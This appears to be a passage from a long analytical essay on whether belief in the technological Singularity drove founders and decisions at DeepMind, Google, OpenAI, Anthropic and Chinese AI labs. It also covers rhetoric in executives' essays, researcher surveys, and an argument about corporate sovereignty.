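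Competition is also the main alternative to Davis's explanation. Two companies that both feared the Singularity could still race towards it if each expected the other to continue. Globethics' *A sense of urgency and the fear of the unfolding dawn* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describing something like this. He says the field is "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race", and that people are not giving themselves enough time to get the next step right. Someone who simply longed for the Singularity would have less reason to complain about the speed.

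### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini ask why people disagree about whether general AI will transform society, setting aside whether it would be good or bad. They call people who expect this transformation "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics", and find a strong and a weak version of each position.

| | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The transformation is certain. | It is likely, but present trends could stop or superintelligence could prove impossible. |
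| Skeptics | Nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead. | Such predictions are possible, but the transformationalists use the wrong curve. |

Kurzweil is their main example of a strong transformationalist, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom of a weak one. Modis, who fits S-curves where Kurzweil fits exponentials, is a weak skeptic. The philosopher Margaret Boden is a strong skeptic because she distrusts very long forecasts in general.

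The weak version of transformationalism is much easier to defend, but Fisher and Severini suspect that it borrows from the strong one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom rejected Vinge and Kurzweil's arguments for the Singularity and relied on surveys of experts instead. About 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the people running the surveys had organised, and people who take general AI seriously were probably more likely to reply. If many respondents had formed their views by reading Vinge and Kurzweil, the surveys restated the old argument as a probability, which made it look more respectable. This is plausible, but Fisher and Severini don't show how many respondents formed their views that way.

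They argue that three assumptions, none of them really technical, divide the camps.

The first assumption is that intelligence can exist outside biology, and that people would recognise it if it did. Philosophers such as John Searle have long doubted this, but the forecast may not depend on whether they are right. A machine that designs better chips would change the world even if Searle were right that it understood nothing.

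Forecasters also disagree about how much history to use. Kurzweil starts with the Big Bang. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who doubts that AI will soon have large economic effects, refused to look more than ten years ahead. Neither choice follows from knowing how a neural network works, so Fisher and Severini have a strong case that historians should have a say in such forecasts.

The third assumption is about whether progress will speed up. Fisher and Severini say this depends on bottlenecks, which get harder to break as technology becomes more complicated, and the innovations that break them. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster, stays steady if the two grow at the same rate, and leads to a Singularity if innovations grow faster.

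They think science can't prove any of the answers to these questions, but that seems too strong for this one. They cite an estimate by economists that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, so a field must double its research effort in that time to keep the same pace. Researchers can measure both this decline and how much of the extra effort AI supplies. They also cite Acemoglu's argument that systems trained on human work will not do better than humans. AI systems have since produced new mathematics, as Jack Clark told the International Monetary Fund, so at least some of the disagreement was technical.

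Fisher and Severini argue more persuasively that belief in inevitability intensifies competition. Suppose the head of a laboratory thinks that rivals will build general AI whatever the laboratory does. Slowing down would then give up its lead without preventing general AI, so the laboratory speeds up. Its rivals see this, conclude that the laboratory will build general AI regardless, and speed up too. Fisher and Severini write that if general AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because "enough powerful competitors" have come to believe that it is.

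Slowing down general AI looks pointless only to people who believe that nobody can stop it. Someone who merely thinks it is possible and close may still try to stop it, as Yudkowsky eventually did. Amodei's essay contains a mild version of the belief that it can't be stopped. He writes that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)", while the risks themselves are "not predetermined", and he gives this as a reason for his company to concentrate on the risks. If he is right about the development, this is a sensible use of effort. But if everyone with influence reasons this way, none of them will try to change whether or how AI is developed.

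### Two essays by chief executives

Amodei published his essay in October 2024, a few weeks after Sam Altman published a much shorter one, *The Intelligence Age*. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares the two closely and treats them as attempts to create a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared and institutionally backed vision of a desirable future reached through technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study science and society, developed the term to explain how governments in the United States and South Korea presented nuclear power. Barkett applies it to companies, which can project such a vision without answering to voters.

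Barkett finds four rhetorical moves in both essays:

- **Self-exemption.** The writer criticises grand prophecy and then makes one. Amodei complains of AI leaders who sound "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He goes on to predict the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.
- **Teleological naturalization.** A choice that companies and investors made appears as the next stage of history. Altman (2024), in *The Intelligence Age*, moves from the Stone Age to the Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and then describes a path to the next age "paved with compute, energy, and human will".
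- **Qualified acknowledgment.** The writer admits a problem but does not let it change the conclusion. Altman concedes that AI will disrupt jobs, then writes, "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do".
- **Implicit indispensability.** The company becomes essential to the story without appearing in it as a business. Altman writes that after thousands of years "we have figured out how to melt sand" and turn it into computer chips, where "we" means humanity. In another sentence, which Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes, he says of AI that "we will solve the remaining problems". Here "we" seems to mean a few companies.

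Barkett concludes that the moves come at least partly from the position the two companies share, not only from the personalities of the two men. As rivals with different attitudes to risk, the men had good reason to sound different, but they built their essays in the same way.

The reading of "we" is sharp and easy to check against the texts, but some of the other readings are less fair to Amodei. Barkett distinguishes real hedging from self-exemption by whether the writer's doubts narrow the claims that follow, and says that Amodei's opening remarks fail this test. But Amodei soon rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days, which he labels "the Singularity". He narrows his forecast to change over five to ten years, citing limits such as the time needed to grow cells and run clinical trials. Barkett also presents Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" as a prediction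 that liberal democracy will triumph for good, but Amodei writes that his strategy "could optimistically lead" there, and that the triumph of democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

Two essays are also a small sample, as Barkett acknowledges, adding that no comparable company has a leader who writes differently. Altman and Amodei might have imitated each other, or both might have drawn on an older tradition, which seems likely to be part of the explanation. Kurzweil was already describing AI as the next stage of evolution in 2001, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Vinge was a university professor when he wrote that the Singularity would happen if it could. A better test would compare essays by company leaders with essays by academics who have no company to promote.

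Barkett has no evidence about readers either, and claims only that the essays attempt to establish a shared vision. The companies have tried to spread that vision. OpenAI used Altman's phrase in *Introducing the Intelligence Age* to explain its first television advertisement, which ran during the Super Bowl. But some readers resisted, including Axios, which complained that Altman did not try to answer experts who fear that a superintelligent AI could turn against its creators.

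### The gentle version

In June 2025 Altman returned to the subject in *The Gentle Singularity*, this time using the older word, "singularity". He wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," and added that the experience was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

Vinge used the event horizon to describe a limit on foresight. Altman claims we have passed it. He keeps the metaphor's implication that there is no way back, but mostly drops the idea that nobody can see what lies ahead. He expected AI systems that could find new insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027. In the 2030s, he wrote, people would still love their families and swim in lakes, although much else would be wildly different.

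Altman's black hole metaphor is less comforting than he makes it sound. According to physicists, someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing unusual while crossing the horizon, but every possible path from there leads to the singularity. By the same comparison, smooth progress in AI would not be evidence that the outcome is safe.

Altman also keeps the merger of people and machines, which Kurzweil described as the next stage of evolution, but presents it as something like a consumer choice. He writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly", and that some people will probably decide to "plug in" to computers through brain implants while many others live much as before.

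The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, doubts that people will merge with machines. After computers overtook people at chess, a person and a computer playing together could for a while beat a computer alone, but now the person adds nothing. Vinge had hoped that such teams might be an early form of superhuman intelligence. If other kinds of work follow the same course, people who connect themselves to machines will not gain much by it, at least in the work that machines do better.

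Altman's account of the Singularity differs most from Kurzweil's on whether it will seem like a rupture. Kurzweil described progress as a continuous curve, but thought that to people without enhanced minds the Singularity would still look like "a rupture in the fabric of human history". Altman also writes that technological progress is continuous: it "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards ...". But he expects that living through the Singularity will "feel impressive but manageable".

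The idea of the Singularity is much harder to test if it happens gradually. Vinge predicted an unmistakable break, and if it never came, people could say he had been wrong. A gradual Singularity can be under way at any time, so a year without dramatic change is not evidence against it. Even a lack of amazement fits the theory, since Altman writes that "wonders become routine" as it unfolds.

Altman's picture of a smooth curve also leaves no obvious reason to stop at any particular model. If there were a visible edge ahead, a government could try to stop before it, but on a smooth curve each new model is only somewhat better than the last. This makes the argument from "thousands of little steps" more persuasive and each step look less alarming.

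However, smoothness guarantees very little, since the hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date is also smooth until then. Altman also expects progress to speed up. He calls present AI tools "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and imagines doing a decade's research in a year, or even in a month, which would be 120 times the old speed. People adapted to the Industrial Revolution, as he says, but they had several generations to do it.

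Steady progress can also have sudden effects. Chess programs improved gradually for decades, but they went from usually losing to the world champion to usually winning in only a few years. Altman claims that people can adapt to almost anything, and Mowshowitz objects that nobody adapts to being decapitated.

### Is a confident forecast a trick?

None of this shows that Altman and Amodei are wrong about what is coming, and Barkett does not say they are. A doctor who warns that an untreated infection will spread also makes a confident prediction from a position of authority, but nobody would call it a rhetorical device if the tests supported it.

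The two men had evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, notes that the best language models of 2019 were barely coherent. By early 2023, the best models could answer questions fluently but did little better than guessing on difficult science questions. When the paper came out, the best models scored higher on such questions than experts with doctorates. Someone who had watched this progress could reasonably expect more of it, and it would have been odd to write about AI without saying so.

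The evidence supports the forecast that AI will keep improving if companies keep paying for larger systems and more research, but it does not show that companies have to keep paying. Progress since 2019 has resulted partly from their decisions to spend the money. A forecast that leaves out this condition is misleading, particularly when the forecaster is one of the people making those decisions.

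Altman and Amodei can also answer that they often call for choices. Amodei says that people will have to fight for democracy. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman proposes first solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems act on what people really want over the long term. He would then make superintelligence cheap and keep any person, company or country from controlling too much of it. In *Introducing AI Futures*, OpenAI lists the principle that human institutions should "retain primacy in the direction of world affairs", and accepts that a small set of serious risks will need collective action.

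Mowshowitz finds Altman's plan empty because its first step is to solve the problem and it does not say how. The criticism is fair, though a short essay could hardly contain a technical solution. Forethought's paper makes a better case that confidence about AI's progress is compatible with human choice. It takes an intelligence explosion seriously and concludes that people will have more decisions to make, because they need to prepare for a much wider range of challenges than alignment. It rejects the "all or nothing" view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment and that AI will solve the remaining problems if alignment succeeds.

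Most of these choices are about how general AI should arrive, not whether or how soon it should. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman warns that without enough infrastructure AI will become "mostly a tool for rich people". The danger is real, but he offers a choice between building many data centres and building too few. Kurzweil was more direct in a 2023 essay titled *Don't delay AI development for large language models*. He could consistently believe that the Singularity was certain and still want it sooner, but arguing against a delay makes sense only if someone could cause one.

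## Did the belief shape the companies building general AI?

When Kurzweil argued against a delay in 2023, some of the people who could have caused one, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, had been reading him for twenty years. Court papers, interviews and a recent biography now make it possible to examine whether that reading guided several important decisions at the companies.

### What would count as evidence

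The most useful evidence dates from before about 2012, when hardly anyone expected to make money from general AI. A founder who talked about superintelligence then had no share price to support and risked looking foolish. For later years, the best evidence is a decision in which a company gave up money or control.

Evidence that believers gave up when the work became expensive, or that companies with no believers in charge made the same choices, would count against the claim that the belief guided these companies. Evidence that leaders wanted a slower pace than the one they were setting would also count against it, because it would suggest that something other than longing for the singularity was driving them.

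The evidence may also support a different desire from the one Davis means, which is a wish to escape death. People can devote their careers to superintelligence because they expect it to cure diseases or answer questions in physics, or because they fear what will happen if the wrong people build it.

### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Legg was a software engineer when he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, the book led him to estimate a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. Most AI researchers dismissed such forecasts at the time, but Legg took his seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he began a doctorate in Switzerland. His thesis was called "Machine Super Intelligence", and Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute gave him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral work, according to *Shane Legg*, a copy of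 his Wikipedia entry.

This is the clearest case of a book about the Singularity changing the career of someone who went on to found a major AI company. It is less clear that Legg wanted what Kurzweil promised. Fandom's *Scenario* reproduces an undated early interview in which he says he doesn't know much about extropians. Asked what he would love to accomplish before he died, he said he wanted to invent a powerful AGI "and have it make the world a much better place", and did not dispute that he would die. A fan wiki is a weak source, but he told TIME much the same thing in 2023. He was also frightened of AI, which he ranked as the number one risk of the century in a 2011 interview.

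Demis Hassabis, who met Legg at University College London in 2009, came to general AI through chess, video games and neuroscience. Sebastian Mallaby interviewed him for more than thirty hours for the biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026). *Book review*, on the website LessWrong, quotes Mallaby's judgement that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd".

But *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Summit. He spoke there in August 2010, on a programme that included "AI against Aging" and "Replacing Our Bodies". Hodson writes that Hassabis's talk, on what AI could learn from neuroscience, was an "alibi", and that he had really come for a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor who funded the conference.

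According to *Book Review*, a Substack post about Mallaby's book, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that Hassabis knew Thiel played chess, so he talked to him about the balance between the bishop and the knight and didn't mention his company. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, and Hassabis pitched the company there.

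Hodson writes that DeepMind raised £2 million, of which Thiel contributed £1.4 million. Mallaby says that Thiel put in $2 million for half the company. The two figures nearly agree, since £1.4 million was worth about $2.2 million in the summer of 2010. Mallaby calls the sum derisory, but says Hassabis had no alternative because nobody else was "crazy enough" to back an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away. The company's two-step business plan, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, had confused British investors.

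The belief shaped DeepMind at this point, mainly by making Thiel willing to fund the company. In a talk at the 2009 Summit, Thiel had said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive. Hodson reports that he thought the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. He had other reasons to hurry, since in 2006 he had pledged $3.5 million to research against ageing. Of the people in DeepMind's early history, he comes closest to having the desire Davis describes.

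But Thiel's partners wanted to know where the product was, and by late 2012, according to *Book review*, he had decided against investing more because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. Those are a contrarian investor's reasons, since someone who mainly wanted the company to bring about the Singularity would have had less cause to mind that other people had started to believe in AI.

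DeepMind's other backers included Horizons Ventures, the fund of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, and two men worried about AI, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had become alarmed after reading Yudkowsky. Musk said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on the technology, not to make a return. One early investor called DeepMind's aim "finding God's algorithm", according to a quotation from Mallaby's book in The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*.

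Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about £400 million, although Facebook had offered more. Over dinner at his house, Mark Zuckerberg spoke enthusiastically about AI, so Hassabis brought up augmented reality and 3D printing to see how he would react. Zuckerberg was just as excited about those, and Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not understand how much more important AI was. Hassabis turned down Facebook, and he also turned down Musk, who lacked the computers. Hodson also reports that DeepMind's founders negotiated a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an ethics board control of any general AI they built.

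Hassabis's decision to turn down Facebook's larger offer is the kind of evidence that could support the claim that the belief guided these companies. It shows that he put general AI ahead of money, and the contract shows that the founders expected to need protection against the misuse of general AI. Neither decision suggests that anyone was trying to escape death.

### Google, Kurzweil and the "foothills"

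The hope was easier to find at Google. Hodson writes that co-founder Larry Page said early in his career that he had built the company solely to found an AI company. Musk later fell out with Page over the future of the human race. Page thought it "speciesist", or prejudiced in favour of one's own species, to worry that AI might replace humanity. His position was closer to Yudkowsky's in 2000 than to Kurzweil's, because he valued superior minds even if people did not become them.

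Page also hired Kurzweil. In 2012 Kurzweil showed him a draft of a book about the brain and asked him to invest in a company based on its ideas. Page persuaded him to do the work at Google instead, and Kurzweil became a director of engineering there that December. His hiring is weak evidence that Google had adopted the Singularity as its goal, though it is sometimes offered as proof. His task was to help computers understand ordinary language, which a search company needs anyway, and his team worked on the short suggested replies in Gmail. Google Brain, the company's main neural-network project, had started the year before without him.

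Google was unusually patient with DeepMind. In 2017 DeepMind charged other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services, spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million. Alphabet had put Google Fiber, its internet provider, on hold when it became clear that a return would take decades. Page's convictions may explain the difference, but DeepMind also brought Google a lot of good publicity and kept hundreds of talented researchers from joining Facebook.

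On 19 May 2026 Hassabis ended Google's annual developer conference by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that the company had debated the line "back and forth" and that he wanted to be authentic. He explained the line that week in a conversation at Stanford University, which McDowell (2026) published as a podcast in June. He used "the Singularity" to mean the era around the arrival of general AI, which he expected in about 2030, give or take a year. He said he had chosen the word because "society needs to hear that" and society did not have long to prepare.

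Hassabis thus uses "Singularity" to mean a period of history. He went on to talk about curing all disease and travelling to the stars, which are both part of Kurzweil's programme, but he did not mention merging with machines or living for ever. He made the remark after more than two hours of product announcements, and it made them sound more momentous. A sincere belief can be good for business, and we can't tell from the venue whether belief or business mattered more.

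The phrase reappeared in August, when Hassabis gave up the daily management of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, quotes it as background to the change, and Hassabis writes that he has been working towards AGI "my whole life". Cai's Reuters report, *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, instead gives as background that the company had missed a planned June launch for its main new model and had lost senior staff to rivals. It also reports that Alphabet's shares fell 4 percent. Both accounts may be accurate, but only Cai's commercial one explains why the change came that summer.

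### OpenAI and Anthropic

Mallaby says every early AI laboratory began with people saying "we mustn't destroy humanity". A theory based only on desire leaves out this concern, and it is hard to understand OpenAI or Anthropic without it.

Musk seems to have become interested in building AI after a conversation with Hassabis frightened him. According to Mallaby, Musk told Hassabis that settling Mars was the most important project in science, because people could go there if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that his AI could build its own rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said he thought he wanted to do AI too. He tried to buy DeepMind but failed, and in 2015 he founded OpenAI with Altman and others as a non-profit rival to Google.

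Altman was saying similar things before OpenAI existed. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public only when Musk sued OpenAI years later. It is good evidence because Altman wrote it privately, before he had anything to sell, and gave the inevitability of AI as a reason to start.

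The same lawsuit brought out evidence of other motives. In a 2017 email to Musk, OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote that the goal was to make the future good and "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They worried about one under Hassabis or under Musk himself. In his diary that year, Brockman asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars, and he may well have meant both what he wrote in the email and what he wrote in the diary.

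Altman has also spent his own money on longer life. In 2018 MIT Technology Review reported that he had paid $10,000 to join the waiting list of Nectome, a company that hoped to preserve brains well enough for someone to upload them later. He told the magazine he assumed his brain would be uploaded. He later put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which aims to add ten years to healthy human life. This is the strongest evidence that the head of a leading AI company has the wish Davis describes.

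There is much less evidence that the wish influenced OpenAI. The closest example is a specialised model that OpenAI built with Retro to redesign the proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. But OpenAI said Altman was not directly involved, and the project was tiny compared with ChatGPT. His separate bets on Nectome and Retro also suggest that he wasn't relying on OpenAI to save him.

As OpenAI grew, it came to look more like an ordinary company. It set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In 2025 it replaced the capped returns with normal shares, though its non-profit foundation kept formal control. These changes could reflect a wish to be rich, or a wish for the Singularity, since building general AI turned out to need enormous sums of money.

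Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted to put more weight on safety. Tallinn led their first large funding round in 2021, so fear of AI had now helped to pay for a second laboratory. Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 and chose not to release it, partly to avoid speeding up the race. By waiting, it probably gave up the position ChatGPT went on to win. Someone who simply longed for the Singularity, or who only wanted money, would have had no reason to hold Claude back.

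Anthropic's restraint did not have the intended effect. According to *Book review*, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. Mallaby writes that once consumers had taken to ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after arguing that doing so would no longer advance the frontier of AI much.

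People who fear general AI may still build it if they expect a careless rival to go ahead. Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

### Profit, curiosity and rivalry

Two situations would help to separate the possible motives.

| Motive | If general AI made no money for years | If every rival agreed to slow down |
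|---|---|---|
| Longing for the Singularity | Carry on | Usually refuse, because people would die waiting |
| Fear of a badly made superintelligence | Carry on while others do | Agree |
| Scientific curiosity | Carry on, perhaps at a university | Agree if the research could continue |
| Profit | Stop | Agree only if profits held up |
| Rivalry | Carry on while rivals do | Agree if the rivals could be trusted |

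Profit is a poor explanation for the early years. Nobody looking for a quick return in 2010 would have chosen general AI, and DeepMind's founders at first took no salary. Profit explains much more after ChatGPT attracted customers in late 2022. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has good reasons to build better AI whatever its founders believe.

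Scientific curiosity is a stronger rival to Davis's explanation, because it was there from the beginning and people made sacrifices for it. When Hassabis was a teenager, his employer offered him more than a million in today's dollars to stay in the games business instead of going to Cambridge, and he refused. He told his Stanford audience that he would have worked on AI in a university if DeepMind had failed. DeepMind gave away AlphaFold's predicted structures for 200 million proteins, though he thought they would have been hugely valuable to keep. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks made today's systems possible, expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked him why he did the research, he said "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

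Hassabis's curiosity is partly metaphysical. He says he wanted to understand the nature of time and reality, found too many big questions for one lifetime, and decided to build a tool that could help answer them. In this account, a short life matters because it limits how many questions he can work on. His wish is closer to that of the teenage Yudkowsky, who also wanted a greater mind to find an answer, than to Kurzweil's.

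Most of the technology also came from curiosity and commerce. In 2012 Hinton and two students built a neural network that recognised photographs far better than earlier programs, which persuaded much of the industry to invest. Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, in 2017 while working on translation. Hassabis called its success with language the only scientific surprise of the past fifteen years. Believers in superintelligence raised early money and kept the companies aiming for general AI, but the transformer, the most important technical step, came from people with a narrower goal.

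Rivalry best explains the pace of development. Hassabis says he would have preferred to develop general AI in something like CERN, the international physics laboratory near Geneva, with the best scientists checking each other's work. He accepts that it might then have arrived ten years later. By Yudkowsky's old figure of 150,000 deaths a day, about 550 million people would die in those ten years. Anyone who mainly hoped that general AI would end death would find that delay terrible. Hassabis thinks specialised systems such as AlphaFold could have cured diseases in the meantime.

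Instead he is competing in the commercial and geopolitical race he has complained about. Altman's call in December for limits on self-improving AI suggests a similar preference. Both men are describing what they would do under an agreement that nobody has offered them, which commits them to nothing. Still, their answers are quite unlike Thiel's in 2009.

The race with China can't explain how the companies began. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google, and Mallaby dates the "China shock" to early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model much stronger than Americans had expected. The reviewer on LessWrong suspects China is mostly a rationalisation for a contest people wanted for "less noble reasons". That fits the history, though it may be too harsh about the present, when Chinese models are serious competitors.

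### Chinese laboratories

China is a useful comparison because, as far as anyone has shown, its AI founders were not involved in the Extropian email list or the Singularity Summit. If the desire for the Singularity leads companies to pursue general AI, Chinese companies should be less interested in building it, unless their founders picked up that desire elsewhere.

In February 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told investors that AGI was the company's primary goal. That September he said at its annual cloud-computing conference that AGI was now a certainty and only a beginning, and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people. His description is close to Good's, although Wu gave it while promoting Alibaba's data centres. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, cited an answer from his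 company's model, Kimi, that giving up on such AI would mean giving up on the upper limit of human civilisation.

Some AI researchers in China also have fears about the technology. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, said in November 2025 that he was positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, above all on jobs. Mallaby spent eight days meeting AI researchers and companies in China in March 2026 and was surprised to find that they "actually do care about AI safety".

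The Chinese government has put more emphasis on using AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027, and it reads like industrial policy. Chinese companies also have less computing power to spare for distant goals. At the January conference, Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power.

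The Chinese companies show that a company can aim at superintelligence without a founder from the Californian movement. The movement may still have mattered, because these companies set their goals after OpenAI had made such goals famous, and some were plainly following its example. A country where the idea of the Singularity was unknown would make a better comparison, but no country with a large AI industry fits.

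### What researchers believe and want

Most of this evidence concerns a few founders, and their employees may see things differently. In 2023 about 600 people at DeepMind, roughly a quarter of the staff, belonged to an internal group for those who were, in Legg's words, "passionate about AGI". That is a lot of people for an idea most of the field had recently laughed at, but most of the staff had not joined.

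Legg also influenced who came to work there. He told job applicants how soon general AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be, to "see how they react to it", because many people thought such talk was completely bonkers. Lila Ibrahim, who became chief operating officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future. A founder can guide a company without giving orders by hiring people who can take the idea seriously. Those who joined may have shared his forecast, his fear or his hope.

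In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. The board's duty was to the mission, not to investors, and one member, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with that mission. The employees may have thought Altman served the mission better, but many also stood to make a lot of money from a share sale that his dismissal had put at risk.

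Surveys cover far more people, most of them outside the leading companies. In late 2023, the largest survey on these questions, by Katja Grace and colleagues, polled 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Taken together, they gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. About half thought there was at least an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct.

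About 68 percent of the surveyed researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but between 38 and 51 percent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Roughly a third wanted AI to progress more slowly, somewhat more wanted it to progress faster, and the rest were content with the current speed. If a longing for the Singularity were widespread in the field, the group wanting faster progress should have been much larger.

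In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Asked to choose, 77 percent gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Still, about 70 percent opposed halting AGI research until there was a way to control such systems fully. The survey also found that 76 percent thought scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce AGI, though it came before the advances of 2026.

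For another 2025 report, Cian O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than four thousand AI researchers. Just over half thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, a far larger share than among the British public, but such optimism is common in most professions.

These surveys didn't measure whether people hoped AI would save them from dying, so they can't test Davis's claim directly. They suggest that ordinary researchers were less committed to general AI than the people who ran the companies. This difference barely weakens the guidance claim, which concerns only the people who make the decisions, but it is evidence against any version in which the whole field shares one desire.

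### A resignation at Anthropic

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He was publicly denying a charge that cynics can still make, that insiders talk about superintelligence, including its dangers, because the talk makes their products sound powerful.

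Coxon's denial is more believable because leaving Anthropic cost him shares. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any. He said he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still had a financial interest in the industry through his OpenAI shares, but publicly saying that OpenAI endangers everyone is unlikely to raise their value. Daniel Kokotajlo had taken a similar risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

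Coxon's sacrifice is evidence that he was sincere, but he might have misjudged the colleagues he described. However, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger still worked there, and a company preparing to sell shares is unlikely to have scripted that answer.

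These insiders share a belief that combines a forecast with a fear. Neither man mentioned longing for the Singularity, and Coxon's belief led him to stop building general AI, though most of his colleagues stayed. Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people at the company justify pushing ahead.

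## Does the Singularity serve corporate power?

Jacob Coxon could leave Anthropic, but neither he nor the people whose lives he thought it was gambling with could stop it from building general AI. Davis is at least as concerned with this kind of power as with anyone's feelings about death. The essay's subtitle describes AI as a mechanism of "corporate sovereignty", meaning that corporations become the final authority over how people live, in place of governments or alongside them.

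The worry about corporate power is much older than AI. Davis quotes an 1825 letter in which Thomas Jefferson feared that banks and wealthy corporations would become a new aristocracy. The new part of the argument is the role it gives to the Singularity.

### The argument in five steps

Davis does not number the steps, but they run roughly as follows:

1. People make technologies for human purposes, so general AI must serve somebody's economic, political or personal aims.
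2. Futurists and companies describe general AI as the next stage of evolution, which hides those aims.
3. Beneath the practical aims lies a wish for immortality. The Singularity, which Davis defines as the total merger of human minds with machines, expresses this wish.
4. The corporation suits the wish, because it already outlives its members and the law already treats it as a person.
5. General AI would join the two. Executives who merged with it could keep their wealth and control for ever, and their corporations would answer to no government.

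Davis calls the Singularity possible rather than probable, but claims that the wish for it already guides the companies.

### The borrowed ideas

The first step comes from the social construction of technology, the view that people shape machines to suit their purposes. Davis takes it from the critic Raymond Williams, who wrote in a book on television that people develop technologies "with certain purposes and practices already in mind". The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker gave the best-known example, the bicycle, in 1984. Young men liked the high-wheeled machines of the 1870s because they were fast and dangerous, while other riders wanted something harder to fall off, so engineers could not determine which bicycle was better on technical grounds alone.

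Joshua Barkan, a geographer who studies law, argues in *Corporate Sovereignty* (2013) that law creates corporate power as well as limiting it. He also argues that corporations and modern states rest on the same principle, a "legally sanctioned immunity from law". Limited liability, which excuses shareholders from paying a company's debts, is a familiar example.

*Towards a critical theory of the corporate form* explains that early modern European states created corporations to govern social life, and often gave them their own courts and exemptions from tax. Merchants began to use the form widely only around the seventeenth century. The British East India Company raised armies, collected taxes and ruled much of India until the Crown took over in 1858. Barkan, in *A Genealogy of the Corporate Person*, argues that people later saw such powers as belonging to a private economy outside politics.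 On this account, corporations and states have always depended on each other and have often been in conflict.

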